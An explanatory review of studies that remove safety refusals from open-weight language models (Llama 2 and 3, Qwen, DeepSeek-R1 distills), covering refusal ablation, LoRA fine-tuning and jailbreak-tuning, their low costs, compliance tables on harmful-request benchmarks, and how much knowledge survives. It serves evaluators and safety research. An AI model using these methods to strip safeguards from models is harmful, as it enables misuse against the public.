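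They then examined two of the models more closely, using prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the opening sentence of the chain often determined whether the model refused, and two openings with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In gpt-oss-20b, the smaller sibling of gpt-oss-120b, the decision formed more gradually. OpenAI had trained that model to reason about its safety policies, whereas no safety training is documented for the small DeepSeek model.

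Refusal ablation made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than it does with ordinary chat models. It also damaged them more, typically reducing their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. An evaluator who ablates a reasoning model and then gives it a long technical task may therefore be testing a noticeably weaker model than the developer published.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's chain of thought partly protects its refusals. The researchers pushed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 away from refusing. This turned 39% of refusals into compliance when they kept the original chain of thought, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when they let the model write a new one under the same push.

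The last figure is probably the most relevant to open weights, because a permanent edit applies both while the model reasons and while it answers. But Yang and colleagues steered the activations of one small model rather than editing its weights, and Yamaguchi and colleagues got weaker results from ablation on a wider set of models. Together the two studies suggest that reasoning makes refusals harder to remove cleanly, but they give no reason to think it makes refusals permanent.

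*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares recent releases in the Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral families with their predecessors and finds that the newer models are not uniformly more resistant to abliteration. Where abliteration works badly, an evaluator can still fine-tune the model instead.

### Pretrained checkpoints

A developer may also publish the pretrained checkpoint, the version from before any refusal training, as Meta did with Llama 3. An adversary could then train that version to follow instructions without training it to refuse. This takes more work than removing refusals from the chat version, which already follows instructions.

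Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that pretrained models refuse some harmful requests. They gave 100 harmful requests to three pretrained models and to the chat models built from them. The pretrained models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%.

Pretrained models may refuse harmful requests partly because recent pre-training data contains text written by chatbots. Developers also filter the data, and some add synthetic text. Neither explains everything, because LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the requests even though its training data was mostly collected before ChatGPT existed. The prompt also matters a lot, because a pretrained model continues text plausibly, and a polite assistant would plausibly decline a harmful request. A commenter on the article reported that Pythia 12B, an older pretrained model, refused 13% of harmful requests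 when given a bare prompt and 100% when the prompt described a conversation with a helpful, polite AI assistant. Many of those refusals were claims of being unable to help.

Researchers disagree about how much of the refusal mechanism exists before chat training. Kissane and colleagues stopped the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 9B and a small Qwen 1.5 model from refusing by ablating their refusal directions, which suggests that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism. The same technique failed on the pretrained LLaMA 1. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, and concluded that later training had built most of the mechanism. OLMo-3 is the better documented case because Ai2 publishes checkpoints from throughout training, but the answer may vary from model to model.

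A chat model with its refusals ablated keeps the other things it learned after pre-training, including how to follow instructions, so it is usually more helpful to an attacker than the pretrained checkpoint. The word "stripping" is therefore somewhat misleading, because it suggests that removing refusals exposes the original model. The pretrained checkpoint may also refuse requests, so evaluators need to measure the compliance of both.

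Even if a developer made the chat model's refusals impossible to remove, that would not stop an adversary who could download the pretrained version instead.

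## Refusal rates of Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 after tampering

Llama 2 and Llama 3 refused most harmful requests when Meta released them, and answered nearly all of them after outside researchers had changed the weights. The work cost less than $200 in 2023, and by 2024 the computing cost less than $3. Researchers got similar results from a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1, and from 21 other open models in 2026. All of these experiments measure how often a model answers harmful requests. Some also rate how good the answers look, but none test whether a harmful answer would work.

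### Llama 2

In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200, without LoRA or any similar shortcut. They estimate that Meta spent about $550,000 on computing for the same model.

On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the original model refused 99.03% and BadLlama refused 2.11%. When each model had three attempts at each instruction, BadLlama answered every one at least once, while the original still refused 98.65%.

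Gade and colleagues thought AdvBench was a weak test because it has little on biological weapons and 24 of its 520 instructions are slight variations on one question about bombs. They had also counted refusals only by searching the replies for phrases like "I cannot". So they wrote their own test, RefusalBench, with 783 requests in seven categories that include weapons, cybercrime and hate speech. Three contractors judged the replies without knowing which model had produced them, and disagreed in only 3% of cases. BadLlama followed about 99.5% of the requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech.

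A model can also avoid a request without refusing it, by answering a slightly different one. To catch this, one human rater scored each reply as completely unhelpful, moderately helpful or very helpful. BadLlama's average fell between moderately and very helpful, so its answers were less helpful than the 99.5% compliance rate suggests. They were still better than those of WizardLM-uncensored, a version of Llama 2 without safeguards that another developer had already published. WizardLM-uncensored followed 60–80% of the requests.

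Three of the same researchers, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, then used LoRA on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat models in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). They needed one graphics processor and less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. Their modified 70-billion-parameter model refused 5 of the 520 AdvBench instructions, just under 1%. On RefusalBench, the original refused 744 of the 783 requests (95%) and the modified model refused 5 (0.6%). A human annotator read all the modified model's RefusalBench replies to find refusals that a phrase search would miss.

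By then, RefusalBench also had 103 requests about copyright, which the training examples did not cover. Including them raises the refusal rate to 1.9%, which means the model refused only about 12 of the 103. The training had therefore weakened refusals on copyright too.

Lermen and colleagues also added a short jailbreak to each AdvBench prompt to test what an attacker could do without changing the weights. The original Llama 2 models still refused 35–55% of the instructions, while the fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-parameter models refused none with the same jailbreak.

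Neither study found much loss of general ability. BadLlama did slightly worse than the original on most of eight standard benchmarks and slightly better on one. The 70-billion-parameter LoRA model scored 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and the original scored 62%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the LoRA model scored 83% and the original 82%.

The unmodified Llama 2 models refused nearly everything, which supports what Meta said about them as released. Meta never claimed that the refusals would survive fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues point out that Meta's paper describes the safety training in detail but doesn't discuss the possibility of someone deliberately undoing it. That is a serious omission for a model with public weights.

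### Llama 3 and the falling cost

In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed Llama 3's safeguards for Palisade Research, the organization behind much of the Llama 2 work. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes on one processor and cost less than $0.50. The 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods cut these times to about one minute and 30 minutes, respectively. The result is an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can attach.

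Volkov describes a fall in computing time from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The comparison is rough, partly because it matches models by their general knowledge, so part of the saving comes from an 8-billion-parameter model having caught up with an older one of 65 billion. The 2022 figure is also extrapolated from a smaller training run that its developers published in 2023. The dollar figures are not quite comparable either, because Volkov reused training examples from the earlier studies and counted only the cost of computing, but the 2024 price was still too low to be a deterrent.

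Volkov measured compliance with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests in several categories. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model fulfilled, as judged by an automated classifier. The models with refusal ablation came from Arditi and colleagues.

| Type of request | 8B as released | 8B, LoRA | 8B, ablation | 70B as released | 70B, LoRA | 70B, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
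| Chemical and biological | 4 | 96 | 98 | 7 | 96 | 100 |
| Cybercrime | 18 | 87 | 94 | 39 | 100 | 99 |
| Misinformation | 23 | 97 | 97 | 40 | 94 | 97 |
| Other illegal activities | 3 | 95 | 91 | 6 | 97 | 88 |
| Harassment | 0 | 96 | 92 | 8 | 100 | 80 |
| General harm | 14 | 86 | 86 | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| Copyright | 27 | 17 | 27 | 33 | 32 | 38 |

The larger Llama 3 model complied with about two in five requests for cybercrime or misinformation even before it was modified. It refused chemical and biological requests much more often, but both removal methods raised its compliance with those to at least 96%.

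Copyright is the exception because HarmBench scores it differently. In the other categories an attempt is enough, so a model that tries to write malware gets credit even if the code doesn't compile. A copyright request counts only if the model actually reproduces the protected text. Removing refusals made Llama 3 more likely to try, but it could not enable the model to reproduce text it hadn't memorized. Reciting a text is a different skill from explaining a procedure, so the copyright result doesn't show that the model's other answers were wrong, but it does show how much a score can depend on whether the scorer checks the content.

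Volkov concludes that fine-tuning did not compromise performance. The MMLU scores, which changed by about two points or less, fit that conclusion better than the scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. After LoRA fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 76% to 68% and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 92% to 87%. Ablation lowered the smaller model's score to 71% and slightly raised the larger one's. Some of these changes may be noise, because Volkov used shortened benchmarks that only estimate the full scores. But the eight-point drop matters because word problems require several correct steps in a row, as would many harmful tasks.

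Volkov also warns that a model with a high compliance rate "may output gibberish". The modified Llama 3's harmful answers looked reasonably good on informal inspection, but Volkov left a proper comparison of their quality for later work.

### DeepSeek-R1

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-R1 used StrongREJECT, a benchmark that tries to measure the quality of harmful answers as well as their number. A second language model acts as judge. It decides whether each reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. The harmfulness score combines the three:

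harmfulness = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal gets an overall score of 0. A non-refusal rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5, and one rated 5 on both scores 1.

Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues published *Illusory Safety* in February 2025, two weeks after R1's release. They used a method they call jailbreak-tuning to fine-tune R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The method adds a jailbreak phrase to the training requests, which makes the model especially vulnerable to that phrase, and then adds the same phrase to the test requests.

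They did the same to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, closed models that customers could fine-tune through online services. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and seldom refused.

The researchers also looked for requests that the distilled model would refuse however they trained it, but found no kind of request that it consistently refused. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, it answered the most frequently refused request seven times and the next most refused 15 times.

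Murphy and colleagues tested the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with about a dozen jailbreak prompts and without changing its weights. They found it somewhat easier to jailbreak than the other models, which is weak evidence against DeepSeek's view that R1 was about as safe as GPT-4o. The test did not measure how the full R1 behaves after fine-tuning, and the distilled model is an imperfect stand-in. It began as one of Meta's models, so some of the refusals that FAR.AI removed may have come from Meta.

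FAR.AI planned to fine-tune the full R1 for its next paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), but the paper appeared in July without results for any DeepSeek model. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. They switched off Qwen3's reasoning to make it comparable with the other models, so the paper adds no evidence about models that reason before they answer.

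### How a damaged model got the higher score

FAR.AI also produced a distilled R1 with a higher harmfulness score than the version it reported. It scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests. Murphy and colleagues read its answers and found that the training had eliminated the model's reasoning and made its replies significantly worse, so the reported version would have been more useful to an attacker.

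They therefore read a selection of answers from the lower-scoring version before reporting it. The answers were typically detailed, but only some included reasoning, which suggests that this version, too, had lost part of its reasoning. This fits the finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues that refusal ablation damages reasoning models more than ordinary chat models.

The judge made another kind of mistake with an automated jailbreak that rewrites requests. The jailbreak changed a question about how to deceive a doctor to get prescription drugs into one about how a fictional character might describe their struggles to a health professional. The judge gave the answer a high harmfulness score, although it would have been little use to someone trying to get the drugs.

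StrongREJECT does give some bad answers low scores. In the July experiments, certain attacks lowered the refusal rate but also garbled the replies, so the harmfulness scores stayed low. But StrongREJECT can't assess whether an answer is correct or complete, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge in that paper, so a detailed, confident set of instructions could get full marks even if it were entirely wrong.

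### TamperBench and its 21 models

The early studies used different requests, scoring methods and amounts of training, so their results are hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Some were pretrained checkpoints and some were chat models. Five were versions of Llama 3 with extra defenses against tampering or jailbreaks.

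The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways. Six involved fine-tuning on harmful examples, including three kinds of jailbreak-tuning. Two involved fine-tuning on harmless text, to imitate a business that weakens a model's refusals by accident. The last altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights. For each combination of model and fine-tuning method, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings. From each set of 40, they picked the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among those where the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

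That limit excludes models like FAR.AI's damaged R1. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. The questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. Hossain and colleagues doubt that a model in this state could give an attacker much practical help.

Even with the limit, at least one method pushed every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no extra defenses all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had already scored 0.64 before any tampering, so tampering had few refusals to remove.

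The choice of method made little difference. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective against 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, but ordinary full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. Fine-tuning on harmless text did less damage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 afterwards, compared with 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

The 0.85 can be broken down with the StrongREJECT formula. Across the malicious attacks, the model refused 10% of requests on average, and the judge rated its replies 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness:

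(1 − 0.10) × (4.82 + 4.75 − 2) / 8 ≈ 0.85

About two-thirds of the shortfall from a perfect score came from the remaining refusals. The 10% refusal rate is well above the 1–2% in the Llama 2 studies, but it is an average over several attacks of varying strength, measured on a different set of requests.

The pretrained Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, and the one with 8 billion averaged 0.84. The two refused at similar rates, 12% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger. The smaller one scored lower mostly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

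Larger models were no harder to tamper with. In preliminary runs with LoRA, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. TamperBench has no results for DeepSeek models, and R1 is nearly ten times the size of the largest model in these runs, but the trend gives no reason to think that R1's size would protect its refusals.

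### Scores that change between runs and judges

Hossain and colleagues scored the same tampered models again with a different automated judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score after malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.76, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.76 to 0.62. Most comparisons between models had the same result under both judges, but this agreement offers limited reassurance because the second judge was a smaller model trained to imitate scores from the first kind of judge.

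Repeating the training can also change the result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models from the Llama and Mistral families on ordinary questions and answers, with safety-related material removed. They trained each model five times on each of two datasets, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. They measured how many of 440 unsafe instructions each version followed.

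Compliance rose substantially every time, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, the same Llama model followed 73% of the instructions with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also varied when the researchers tested a single finished model repeatedly, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. This variation was generally larger after fine-tuning.

Fraser and colleagues also used an automated judge. It agreed well with human raters, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it made some errors. In one case, it counted an essentially harmless reply to a hate-speech request as compliance. The researchers scored the replies to hate-speech requests with a separate toxicity detector and found that, for one of the Llama models, further training raised the compliance rate without making the replies much more toxic.

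Errors of this size can't explain the fall in Llama 2's refusal rate from 95% to 0.6%, but they matter for smaller differences, such as whether one tampered model is slightly more harmful than another. They probably also make TamperBench's worst-case figures a little too high, because the highest of 40 noisy results is usually high partly by chance.

### Willingness and ability

For every model whose weights these researchers changed, the experiments refuted the claim that a downloaded model will go on refusing harmful requests. In FAR.AI's *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy and colleagues go further, saying that releasing any model that users can fine-tune also releases its "evil twin", equally capable and usable for any malicious purpose within its abilities. There is strong evidence that such a model will comply with harmful requests, but the evidence that it is equally capable comes mostly from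 general exams like MMLU.

TamperBench found that when tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell by at least as much. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical skills in biology research. A tampered model could therefore keep its general knowledge and lose some of the skills that matter for biological weapons, or the reverse, and its MMLU-Pro score wouldn't show this.

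Willingness can also vary by topic. Hossain and colleagues compared changes in StrongREJECT scores with changes in compliance on the biological, chemical and cyber requests that Dombrowski and colleagues had written. The rank correlation was 0.66, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the changes in the same order. A general harmfulness score like StrongREJECT therefore only partly predicts how a stripped model will respond to requests about weapons.

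Murphy and colleagues argue that once every attacked model complies with harmful requests, the main question is how well each one can help. They consider this very hard to answer because nobody can try out a model's harmful instructions in the real world, and a public benchmark detailed enough to check them could also guide attackers.

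## Hazardous knowledge before and after safeguard removal

In a July 2025 study for FAR.AI, Dombrowski and colleagues separately measured how often models answered dangerous requests and how much knowledge of the underlying science they contained. They did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct. The study covers 11 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Removing the safeguards made most of these models answer dangerous requests far more often and left their knowledge almost unchanged.

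### How the study measured knowledge and willingness

Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP, taking as the model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D was most probable as the first token of its reply. This method records an answer even when the model would probably refuse. For example, if a model gives a 60% probability to starting with "I", as in "I can't help with that", 20% to B, and less to each of A, C and D, its recorded answer is B.

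The researchers measured the models' willingness to comply with their set of 1,111 harmful requests, using StrongREJECT's automated judge to check whether each reply was a refusal. One language model wrote the requests, and a second filtered out those it classified as safe. The set has no reference answers, so a fluent but completely wrong reply counts as compliance.

Where they could, they removed each model's safeguards in two ways: LoRA fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and refusal ablation. They also fine-tuned each model on 50 or 1,000 harmless examples to test whether this accidentally weakened its refusals.

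### Accuracy and compliance in 11 models

The table gives the biology results as percentages. "Fine-tuned" means fine-tuned on the harmful examples. Ablation results are missing for the largest Llama model, which was too big for the researchers' hardware, and for the smallest Qwen model, in which they found no suitable refusal direction.

| Model | WMDP accuracy, as released | Fine-tuned | Ablated | Compliance, as released | Fine-tuned | Ablated |
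|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 | 57 | 56 | 2 | 58 | 67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 | 67 | 66 | 3 | 70 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 73 | 74 | 0 | 73 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 | 82 | 82 | 39 | 81 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 82 | 82 | 18 | 78 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 | 85 | – | 3 | 80 | – |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 51 | 45 | – | 74 | 51 | – |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 67 | 67 | 65 | 75 | 79 | 92 |
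| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75 | 75 | 74 | 43 | 98 | 99 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 81 | 82 | 81 | 20 | 95 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84 | 84 | 84 | 21 | 92 | 98 |

Larger models scored higher. Removing the safeguards changed accuracy by no more than two points in every model except the smallest Qwen, which lost six. The chemistry and cyber scores were just as stable.

Compliance changed much more. Four of the six Llama models answered at most 3% of the biological requests as released, and between 58% and 98% after one of the two removal methods. The two 70-billion-parameter models answered more as released, 18% for Llama 3.3 70B and 39% for Llama 3.1 70B. Dombrowski and colleagues discuss Llama 3.3 70B but left Llama 3.1 70B out of their charts because its results overlapped with those of the newer model. The charts therefore make the Llama family look less compliant than it was.

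The Qwen models had weaker refusals. Even the largest answered about a fifth of the requests in all three subjects with its safeguards intact. Someone who had read only Alibaba's own evaluation would have expected a more cautious model, but that evaluation didn't cover weapons, so the two results don't conflict. The smallest Qwen model refused so little that fine-tuning it on harmful examples made it less compliant.

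Fine-tuning on harmless examples also removed many refusals. After 1,000 such examples, compliance with the biological requests rose from 3% to 77% in the largest Llama model and from 0% to 86% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Harmful examples had raised the smaller model's compliance to only 73%. The result is more surprising because many of the harmless examples contained explicit refusals. Hossain and colleagues found a much weaker effect on a similar Llama model, though they used different training text and a score that also reflects how good the answers look.

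The longer harmless training also caused the largest loss of knowledge in the study. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the cyber questions fell from 63% to 54%.

### Why the study multiplies the two

Dombrowski and colleagues know of no benchmark that puts realistic attack questions to a model and has experts check the answers, which would be the ideal test. They instead multiply the measures of knowledge and compliance, and call the product effective dangerous capability. It is near zero for a knowledgeable model that always refuses and for a compliant model that knows no biology, neither of which helps an attacker. An average would be about a half in both cases.

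If a hypothetical large model has 85% accuracy and its compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the product of accuracy and compliance rises from 0.04 (0.85 × 0.05) to 0.81 (0.85 × 0.95). The largest Llama model had 85% accuracy, but it complied with 80% of the biological requests after fine-tuning, so its product was 0.68.

A simple correction removes most of the effect of guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest, it gets a quarter of its guesses right:

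accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

Solving for *k* gives

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing lowers an accuracy of 0.55, roughly that of the smallest Llama model, to 0.40, and an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.80. If both models comply with 95% of requests once their safeguards are removed, multiplying accuracy by compliance gives 0.52 and 0.81 before the correction, and 0.38 and 0.76 after it. The large model therefore looks about one and a half times as dangerous as the small one without the correction, and twice as dangerous with it. The correction is approximate, since a model that can rule out one or two options does better than blind guessing.

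Correcting for guessing makes more difference on the cyber questions, where the scores are closer to chance. The smallest Llama model got 36% of these right and the largest got 62%. After the correction, the scores are 15% and 49%, a more than threefold difference.

### A wide gap and a dangerous model

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. The next table applies their formula to the biology results for Llama. It uses the fine-tuned models because that series includes the largest model.

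| Model | As released | Fine-tuned | Safety gap | Fine-tuned, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The gap doesn't widen steadily with model size. Llama 3.1 70B has about the same small gap as the one-billion-parameter model because it already answered 39% of the requests when Meta released it. A small gap doesn't indicate strong safeguards, since a developer could eliminate the gap by not training the model to refuse requests at all.

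The effective dangerous capability of the models with their safeguards removed rises with size, roughly doubling from the smallest Llama model to the largest. A little over half of the rise comes from greater knowledge. The rest comes from greater compliance, because fine-tuning left more refusals in the smallest models.

In the Qwen family, the gap widens mostly because the larger models refuse more before their safeguards are removed. For models stripped by ablation, the product rises from 0.60 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.82 at 72 billion, while for the released models it falls from 0.50 to 0.18. The gap hardly changes between the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models.

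The removal method also affects the ranking. Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.81 after ablation, while a model almost six times its size, which the researchers could only fine-tune, scores 0.68. The larger model has slightly more knowledge, so the difference almost certainly comes from how thoroughly each method removed the refusals.

### What fine-tuning did to the answers

Dombrowski and colleagues also gave each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate the written answers. Fine-tuning typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rating fell from 93% to 70% after training on the harmful examples. Ratings fell less for larger models, and the largest model's rating fell only from 97% to 92%.

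Ablation did far less damage. It changed the ratings by two points or less in every model except the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which lost five.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 73% on WMDP's biology questions both before and after fine-tuning. The WMDP scorer uses only the probabilities of the first token, so it can't detect whether a model has become worse at writing answers. Some of the loss in written answers may be stylistic, since a fine-tuned model imitates the replies in its training examples. Either way, the product doesn't account for this loss, so it probably overstates what an attacker would get from a model stripped by quick fine-tuning.

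### Which tests a developer can run with safeguards on

As released, the smallest and largest Llama 3 models answered 2% and 3% of the biological requests, but they got 57% and 85% of the knowledge questions right. A developer who tested only the biological requests would see almost no difference between them. When a model's safeguards are on, open-ended tests mostly measure refusal, but a multiple-choice test can still measure its knowledge.

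This is partly good news for developers. Without its safeguards, Beam would probably score about the same on WMDP's chemistry questions as Reflection reported with them on. Meta's WMDP results for Code World Model are also informative, as long as refusals did not lower them. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's refusal tests cannot be used to estimate how much hazardous knowledge their models had.

The shortcut works for these models because their safeguards are trained refusals. Some developers instead try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous material. Fine-tuning can bring that material back, so the released model might score lower than a modified one. The shortcut also doesn't extend to hacking challenges or trials with human users. A refusal can end the attempt in those tests, so leaving the safeguards on is much harder to justify.

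### Whether the product measures dangerous help

Multiplying a model's compliance rate by its accuracy gives the share of requests it answers correctly only if compliance and accuracy are independent, and they may not be. A model might refuse the requests it could answer most accurately, or it might answer the easy ones and refuse the hard ones.

Dependence between accuracy and compliance is a problem mainly for models that refuse some requests and answer others, and much less of one for a thoroughly stripped model. If a model could answer 85% of the requests correctly and complies with 95% of them, between 80% and 85% must meet both conditions, so the product of the two rates, 81%, is close to the true share however the two are related. For Llama 3.1 70B as released, with 83% accuracy and 39% compliance, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 39%.

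The weaker assumption is that a model gets dangerous requests right as often as it gets WMDP questions right. WMDP asks for facts, but someone planning an attack would need a model to adapt a procedure to the equipment at hand, notice mistakes and work out why a step had failed. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much several Claude models gained from reasoning before they answered. The gain was one percentage point on WMDP's biology questions, 17 on a test of planning DNA cloning experiments, and 25 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. WMDP's biology section therefore mostly tests recall, and a model could lose much of its ability to reason without its score falling.

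Results from newer models support the same conclusion. Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions in 2026, slightly below the 65% that Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, scored. The two results come from different laboratories, so a difference of a few points means little. But Beam scored about twice as high as human experts on a practical test of work with dangerous pathogens, so the WMDP scores are poor evidence that open models made no progress in those two years.

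Some of the errors come from counting every non-refusal as compliance, even when the answer is harmless. Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* used one automated judge to identify refusals and another to decide whether the remaining answers were harmful. Across 32 stripped models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, the second judge found about 75% of the remaining answers harmful, and the rest apparently contained nothing harmful.

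The same paper describes two other 2026 studies that distinguish compliance from skill. David and Gervais found that ablation raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised the score on a set of security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Carleo and colleagues found that ablated coding models complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their success rate depended on their size.

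### Questions with known answers

Researchers can directly test whether a model still answers correctly after an attack on its refusals if the refused questions are harmless and have known answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or mathematics questions, then attacked these refusals in eight ways and checked the answers. The biology questions came from WMDP, and most of the mathematics questions came from GSM8K, a set of word problems.

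They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys, counting only the questions the model answers:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 93.9% of the word problems. In one attack, a second language model keeps rewording the question until the first one answers. This attack reduced the model's accuracy by 91%, to about 8% of the problems it answered. A compliance test would have counted all of those answers, right or wrong, as successes for the attacker.

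Fine-tuning the refusals away reduced accuracy little or not at all on either subject. This supports the FAR.AI study's assumption that models keep their knowledge when their safeguards are removed. But the test conditions favored this result, because Nikolić and colleagues had added the refusals themselves and then removed them by training on correct question-and-answer pairs from the same subject. A developer's own refusals may be more entangled with the rest of the model, and an attacker may not have a set of correct answers to train on.

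To test real refusals, researchers reworded math word problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking but kept the same numbers and solutions. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of these. Jailbreaks got it to answer, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about unicorns and potions. These attacks changed only the prompt. An evaluator could give the same kind of problem to an open model with its safeguards removed to test whether it reasons less accurately when a request sounds dangerous, which WMDP can't show.

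### The cost to reasoning

Several recent studies have measured how ablation affects scores on general tests, and all of them found that the models kept most of their knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports results on 1,000 MMLU questions for six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Five of the scores changed by less than one point, and the sixth fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. Erasing a random direction instead, as a control, changed the scores by 0.6 points or less. The models had to answer almost immediately, so the test would not have detected damage to longer reasoning.

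Ablation can reduce a model's mathematical ability more than its general knowledge. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared three published versions of ablation on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.6 points. Changes on GSM8K, a math test, ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8.

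Both extremes came from the same model, Yi-1.5-9B. One version of ablation cut its GSM8K score from 70.9% to 52.1%, while another raised it to 72.4%. Young suggests that the model's representations of refusal and mathematics may overlap. If so, a careful edit can apparently avoid most of the overlap. But the study reports the number of remaining refusals only for the version that cut the score to 52.1%, so the other versions may have preserved mathematical performance partly by removing fewer refusals.

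The damaged Yi model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, so an evaluator who used that test alone would have concluded that the model was intact. An evaluator could make the same mistake with WMDP, because its biology questions depend little on reasoning.

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young tested newer and mostly larger models on knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding. Among the 42 main models with their safeguards removed, the average change across five benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. An average can hide a larger loss in one skill. For example, one edited version of OLMo 2 lost 13.2 points on a coding test.

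Another experiment in the same study had a much worse result. A modified form of ablation left Gemma 4 31B with a refusal rate about 20 points lower than the standard form did, so it would look better if only compliance were measured. But it also lowered the model's score on one coding test by 53 points and its score on MMLU-Pro by about 10.

People who make these edits often check for damage by measuring how much the first token's probabilities change on harmless prompts. In Young's data, that measure did not correlate with loss of ability. Comparing whole answers worked better, which makes sense because small errors can accumulate over a long reply.

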